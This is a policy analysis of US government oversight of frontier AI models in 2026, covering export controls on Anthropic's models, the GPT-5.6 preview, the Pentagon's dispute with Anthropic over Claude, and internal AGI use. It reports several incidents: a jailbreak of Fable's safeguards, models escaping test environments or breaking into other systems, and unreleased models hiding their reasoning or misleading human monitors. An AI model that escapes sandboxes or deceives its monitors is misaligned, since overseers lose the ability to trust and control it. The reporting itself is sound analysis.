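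Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the review. It was to work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
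2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before the public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. If a developer gave a covered model to the government on 1 September, to hospitals and power companies 30 days later, and to everyone else 60 days after that, the public would get it at the end of November. The order would have governed only the first month of that wait.

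The order also doesn't specify how to resolve disagreements between the developer and officials, including who prevails if the developer wants a partner that officials distrust and what officials may do if the tests alarm them. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could run a research laboratory but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order doesn't cover the developer's internal use of the model.

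Section 3 of the order also says that nothing in the section may be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, a clause the White House has cited ever since. But officials keep the powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't go to court to hold officials to the word "voluntary".

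Section 2 of the order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government would therefore help distribute models it had tested.

The order also moved authority within the government. The NSA director would set the threshold, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, would only be consulted. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that the change followed a push to assign national security priorities on AI to the traditional security agencies.

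The order is mostly evidence against the idea that officials get early access first and make demands later. Mythos had alarmed officials, and they mainly asked for early access to the next such model. But in the same document they also asked for a part in choosing that model's first users, so at least some of them never saw access as enough.

### 12 June: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, one week after Trump signed the order. Both were built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block hacking requests, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners.

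In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations, which together with its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had notified the government of the release date several times and nobody objected. But according to several sources in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business), the government had made it clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order.

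Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and had told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

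On Friday at about 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, used either model in any country, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Lutnick relied on export controls, which Lawfare noted the government had never before enforced to control access to an AI model. Axios remarked in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that Anthropic was now under export controls and on the Pentagon's blacklist at the same time.

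The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says that the 1 p.m. call was the first it heard of a national security threat, that the caller gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security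 and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

If that is right, the officials whose job was to test the model were less worried about it than the officials who heard about it by telephone. Early access didn't lead to any known demand, but a tip from a private company three days after the release did. Taken alone, these events suggest that officials will act on alarming news about a model whatever the source.

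In another account, the government's own knowledge mattered more. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, because the growing list of Mythos users had damaged the agency's trust in Anthropic. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the controls to a suspicion that China had obtained access to Mythos. All of these claims come from anonymous sources, and Gizmodo advised readers to keep in mind that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

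The accounts are compatible. How alarming a jailbreak is depends on the abilities it might unlock, and NSA staff had spent part of the spring learning what Mythos could do. They may already have wanted controls, and Jassy's call would then have given them an occasion to ask for them. In that case, operational access contributed to the demand, but testing access contributed little.

The government eased the controls in two stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.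 One of those commitments was to cooperate on protocols for future models. Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to those models, so in this case a demand for control led to more access.

### GPT-5.6: a preview, then a request

During the Fable dispute, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were ready. OpenAI was close to releasing such a model.

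OpenAI showed US officials its plans and the models' capabilities and then, "at their request", began with a limited preview, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-5.6 came in three versions, of which Sol was the most capable. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the models to the government for about a month and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June.

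Two White House offices, one run by the national cyber director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

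OpenAI's test results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, Sol was competitive with the April version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "critical", the level it uses for the most serious cyber risks.

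This episode fits the causal chain better than any other in 2026. Officials previewed a model, judged it by what they saw, and then asked for a role in its release. The company confirmed this order of events, and the request concerned the same abilities that the previews had revealed.

Still, the timing doesn't suggest that seeing the model was enough to prompt a request. OpenAI had been giving previews for weeks before the first reports of one, and the order against Fable came during those weeks. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. Capability alone doesn't easily explain the request either. In early May Axios described GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, as matching Mythos, yet if GPT-5.6 was the first model to draw a request before launch, GPT-5.5 was released without one. The administration official who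 spoke to Axios in June did not think any other model had reached the bar that Mythos set, so officials may have rated GPT-5.5 lower than Axios did. If they didn't, the politics had changed more than the technology between the two releases.

The previews do seem to have affected when officials acted and how much disruption they caused. Officials could make their comparison before GPT-5.6 launched, and the result was a 13-day delay for a product that hardly anyone was using yet. They acted on Fable after its launch and took away a model that, by Anthropic's account, had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

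The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's descriptions of how they were chosen differ. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public announcement says only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with employees than with the public, which is some reason to prefer the memo's description. But none of these reports mentions officials rejecting a customer, and without a rejection it's hard to tell whether they were approving customers or only giving feedback.

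CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead. All three versions were due to launch publicly two days later. Altman had hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, so officials delayed it for about as long as OpenAI had expected once it agreed to their request.

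### Gold Eagle and the August framework

The executive order had also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. As the order describes it, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms that they are real, and helps decide which repairs come first. If two companies' AI systems found the same flaw in a widely used program, for example, the clearinghouse could keep the companies from duplicating work and get the repair to the most exposed users. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part.

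The order gives the clearinghouse no part in deciding who may use a model. But a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that decision. Companies would need explicit government approval for the partners in future early releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That would go beyond the joint selection in section 3 of the order and leave little purpose for Glasswing or for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, whose members the companies had picked.

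The evidence for this is thin. It comes from two anonymous people, and a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. But the claim is consistent with what officials had done since April. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111, had a telecommunications company removed from Mythos, and vetted the first customers for GPT-5.6. A permanent arrangement would have made such interventions routine, and officials would no longer need to be alarmed by a particular model before asking for a say.

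A practical objection to such a routine was that American officials had no say over who could use Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just unveiled the model on the day CNBC reported the routine, and it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, complaining that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules.

The framework for reviewing models was due at the beginning of August. The White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the companies had come to review a current draft, so the framework may have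 been less finished than the White House said. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to it.

Without the text, outsiders, including companies that weren't at the meeting, can't tell whether the framework settles the points the order left open, such as who prevails in a disagreement over partners. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that these companies wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

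### The autumn accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead kept the United States to self-regulation, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Each company pledged to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they didn't break into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method.

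Unlike the June order, the accord applies to models during training as well as after release, so it is the only one of the year's measures that clearly covers the companies' internal conduct. Officials took an interest in that conduct but asked for almost no role in it, and the reports go to the board rather than to the government.

Early access doesn't explain the accord very well either. As Mascellino notes, the wording about hacking followed a series of admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments or into other people's systems. Officials were responding to incidents the companies had disclosed, some of which had harmed outsiders. The White House also still cared who could see new models. That same September, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with British testers, Reuters reported.

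On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA reported that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will aim to meet and review compliance. Officials can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the White House statement, as CNA reported it, mentioned no penalty for missing them.

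The meeting also touched on discoveries about cryptography that AI companies had recently made. The task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA reported no request to hold back the models responsible. Senior officials had learned of a worrying capability, and their public response was to reassure people. They may have asked for more in private, as they had with GPT-5.6 before The Information reported that request.

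### Is the system voluntary?

When Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." The official, who cited the executive order, said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model and that all testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

Critics on both the left and the right think the arrangement is voluntary only on paper. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post written on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, reached a similar view. It argues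 that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model when the government asked it to limit its own. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

An ordinary licensing system forbids an activity without permission, grants permission to those who meet its criteria, and penalises anyone who goes ahead without permission. The Fable order was a licence requirement, whatever the government called it, because for 18 days Anthropic needed approval to let foreigners use two models and faced prosecution if it did so without approval. The order had no published criteria, which made it worse for the company than an ordinary licence.

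GPT-5.6 is a harder case because no law prevented OpenAI from launching on 26 June, and the company presented its decision as a voluntary step towards a quicker general release. The Center for American Progress says the July clearance formalised government approval. That is too strong a claim to rest on a remark by an unnamed source that the White House disputed. The Center is more convincing about the threat. A person familiar with the Fable episode told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House," and two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI's lawyers could hardly have treated a White House request as a suggestion.

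So the official's statement may be accurate about the law that applied to GPT-5.6 but a poor description of how the company came to release the model. If the August framework contains criteria, the companies that have read it now know more about what is expected of them, which addresses part of the complaint from June. Criteria would also make the process look more like licensing.

A developer could test whether the government's requests are voluntary by declining one and releasing its model anyway. Anthropic came closest to doing this, if the official who said that persuasion had failed on Friday morning was right. Lutnick's letter arrived that afternoon.

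## When the government is the user: the dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began months before the company announced Mythos and did not concern a release. The armed forces were already using Claude, and Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses they might want. Officials, who knew the system as customers, demanded that the company drop the prohibitions because they wanted to decide how the government could use it.

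### What the contract allowed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Judge Rita Lin issued it in August, in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also had Claude Gov, a line of models for national security users. The department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

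Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. Once a model was running on military systems, the company couldn't alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also couldn't see the department's prompts, so if an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift through the messages of a million Americans, the company would have had no direct way of finding out. The model might have refused, because Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests, and this possibility later became important in court.

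### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It objected to use in weapons for a different reason, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. Only the weapons objection would weaken as Claude improved, because the surveillance objection would apply even to a flawless model.

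Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, while Michael described it as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

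In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that the department had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

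Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial production, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

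In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access that Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The ban

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a firm making boots for the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth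 had no statutory basis for that part of the order.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company estimated would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed in force.

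On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach an agreement. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with Michael's memo from two days earlier, in which he had called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

### Where the demand came from

Officials had used Claude for about two years, found it good, and wanted to use it more widely. A preview of an unreleased model does not seem to have prompted the dispute. The department tested each Claude model before putting it on its own systems, but nothing in Lin's account connects the demand to a test result.

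The Pentagon had also come to depend on Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A spokesperson told MeriTalk only in October, more than seven months after Trump's order, that the department had stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

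Officials who depend on Claude have more reason to care about its terms than those who have only seen a demonstration, because a commander whose staff use it every day has to know whether it will be available for the next task. But dependence can't fully explain the dispute, because the department had accepted the same two bans for years without treating them as a security risk. Hegseth's January order also covered every AI supplier, including any that the department hardly used. It was a general policy about who should set the terms, and Claude was the case in which a supplier resisted.

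The department also did not depend entirely on Claude. If it had thought Claude irreplaceable, it could hardly have ordered its removal, and compulsion would have been the only useful threat. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that he expected to manage without it. Other officials were less sure. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that they still wanted Mythos in May, while government lawyers were defending the designation in court.

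Officials who relied on Claude also wanted fewer limits on what they could do with it, whereas those who had previewed GPT-5.6 wanted fewer people to have it. Both kinds of access may therefore lead officials to demand a role, but testing access may push developers to be more cautious with the public, while operational access may push them to be less cautious with the government.

### OpenAI's contract

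OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin's order reveals little about the terms, but it mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed to. Given Hegseth's January order, the contract probably also included the "any lawful use" wording.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a competitor, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight, but whether the layer would work is still a fair question. It would presumably consist of technical safeguards, such as filters that stop certain requests, whereas Anthropic's bans named forbidden purposes and relied on the department to respect them. Unlike a contract clause, a filter can block a use, but only if it can detect the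 forbidden purpose from the request. Someone who asks a model to match names with addresses may be planning a census or a round-up.

The deal also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the department now had an alternative to Claude. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

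### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation rested on its own statute. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

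Their final rulings also point in opposite directions:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The main risk it cited was that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government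 stopped relying on that claim and argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the department tests new versions and decides when to install them.

The D.C. Circuit instead considered whether Anthropic's conduct fell under a statute covering the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

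The courts also gave different weight to what seem to be the same two incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied on both. In one, Claude wouldn't answer questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic said that a potential operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The other incident was an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

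Lin's version is more detailed and makes the incidents look minor. But the appeals court only had to find that the department's fear was reasonable, and a model that has wrongly refused scientists could wrongly refuse soldiers. The evidence supports a concern about reliability much better than a suspicion of sabotage.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority's reading could apply to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety layer might also qualify as a risk if it blocked a task the department considered authorised, although a safeguard the department had accepted in the contract would be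 harder to call a risk.

Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said the majority had extended a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

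The September ruling is the latest on the merits and may not be the last. It lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Officials appealed to democracy. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions to the law, an officer planning an operation would have to consult a dozen companies' terms of service, which might conflict.

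This argument is strongest where Congress has considered a practice and allowed it, and weaker where Congress has never considered it. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone location records, collect public posts and keep images from street cameras. Tracking one person through this material might take a team of analysts a week, so the agency would do it only for serious suspects. An AI system could do it for everyone in a city overnight. Each step might still be lawful, even though no legislator had voted for citywide tracking.

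Where the law is silent, an "all lawful uses" clause would let the department go ahead until a court or Congress stopped it, while Anthropic's ban would make it wait or use another model. Under the clause, the department's own lawyers would be the first to judge what was lawful. Because surveillance is usually secret, it might be years before outsiders could challenge that judgment.

But a gap in the law doesn't make a company the right body to fill it. "Mass surveillance" is a vague term, and someone has to decide whether a search of 10,000 people's records qualifies. Anthropic's terms would have given the company a large part in that decision, and it could have changed its mind for commercial reasons. Its ban would also have covered only Claude, whereas a statute would bind the department whichever model it used.

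The argument about weapons depends less on the law. Anthropic knew how Claude tended to fail, and the department knew how it meant to use the system, so each had information the other lacked. Manufacturers routinely state the safe limits of their products. Climbing rope, for example, has a maximum load printed on the label, and a buyer who exceeds it takes the risk. Anthropic could have given a similar warning and left the decision to the department. Its reason for going further is understandable, since the people most at risk from an unreliable weapon are not the buyers. Still, a ban based on unreliability should include a test for lifting it, or it becomes a permanent objection to the use itself.

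It is also unclear how much Anthropic was refusing by the end. Michael told CNBC in November that the company wouldn't allow its software in "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. According to the facts Lin treated as undisputed, Anthropic had refused only two uses and had offered to drop most other limits. Michael may have been describing the older terms, or the department may have read the weapons ban very broadly.

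### A refusal to sell, or a veto

Michael's memo accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". Anthropic thought it was declining to sell a product for two purposes. One way to distinguish a veto from a refusal to sell is to ask whether the government could still carry out its policy after the company said no. Here it could, because OpenAI signed a contract within hours and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Over a period of months, then, Anthropic's position was a refusal to sell.

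If a headquarters had built its planning around Claude and discovered at two in the morning, with minutes to decide, that its next step might cross one of Anthropic's lines, it couldn't change suppliers in time. Under the arrangement Michael described, it would have to phone the company and ask, which would give Anthropic something close to a veto, however rarely it was used. Lawfare criticised the designation as legally flawed but accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

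The contract alone wouldn't have stopped the headquarters. Anthropic couldn't see what was happening or switch the model off, so the officers could have gone ahead and left any legal dispute for later. Only a refusal by the model could have stopped them. The department can test for such refusals, keep a second system ready, or decline to buy Claude, and none of these requires Anthropic to change its terms.

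The same distinction applies to the government. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Lin stressed that the department was free to do so. Telling other federal agencies and private companies to drop the supplier goes well beyond that. Lin called it an exercise of sovereign power, which the Constitution limits more strictly than a customer's choices. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is closer to a customer's decision because it concerns only the department's own supply chain, though it also affects contractors' choices.

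By November the relationship had ended, and neither side had changed its position. Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, and Anthropic had kept its two bans. Officials had gained no say over the terms on which Anthropic sold its models, but they had shown other suppliers what could happen if they refused.

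## How demands could grow if the system were an AGI

In 2026, American officials and developers argued about which outsiders could use a model and what the armed forces could do with one. The company that built an AGI would be its first user, so the system might do its most important work before either question came up. To influence that work, officials would need a say in how the company used its own model, which they barely asked for in 2026.

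### The decisions inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), gives two reasons why a company might keep its best system for internal use. Researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, and a system that could do their work might turn a staff of hundreds into the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling the system would also let competitors use it to catch up. At some point, the company might gain much more from using the system for its own research than from selling it to customers.

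In that research, the system could suggest experiments, write the code and run the tests. The results would go into a better system, which would then take over the job. With each round, the human researchers would do less of the work and probably understand less of it.

The early stages of this are already visible. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026). Anthropic also regularly tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. But research as a whole has sped up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly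 faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used the model "heavily" for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't evidence of a plan to withhold AGI.

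By November the gap between internal and public models seemed large. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading version of it. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' abilities are public knowledge. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

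Keeping a dangerous model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but the model itself can still cause harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

If a company had an AGI and kept it, someone would have to decide what it worked on. The same AI agents could look for flaws in hospital software, develop drugs or design the company's next model, but computing power used for one task would be unavailable for the others. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, a fictional developer called OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its best model as researchers. At that rate, one more percentage point of computing power would run about 40,000 more copies. A government worried about its power grid might care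 more about getting those 40,000 copies to work on the problem for a month than about when the company releases its next model.

The company would also decide whether to release the system at all, and if it chose not to, officials with a role only in releases would have nothing to decide. The June executive order has this weakness because it counts the 30 days of government access back from a model's release to trusted partners, and a model they never receive has no release date. *AI 2027* describes a similar problem in Britain. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with British testers before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government is told nothing about a system that OpenBrain uses only internally.

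Better wording would solve part of this. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some of the texts explicitly include internal use.

### A government project

In *The Project* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence.

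He thought the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, rather than have soldiers seize their laboratories. He expected the defence department to treat the result much as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expected Congress to pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Officials would then take part in every kind of decision, including what the system worked on and whether to delay the next training run.

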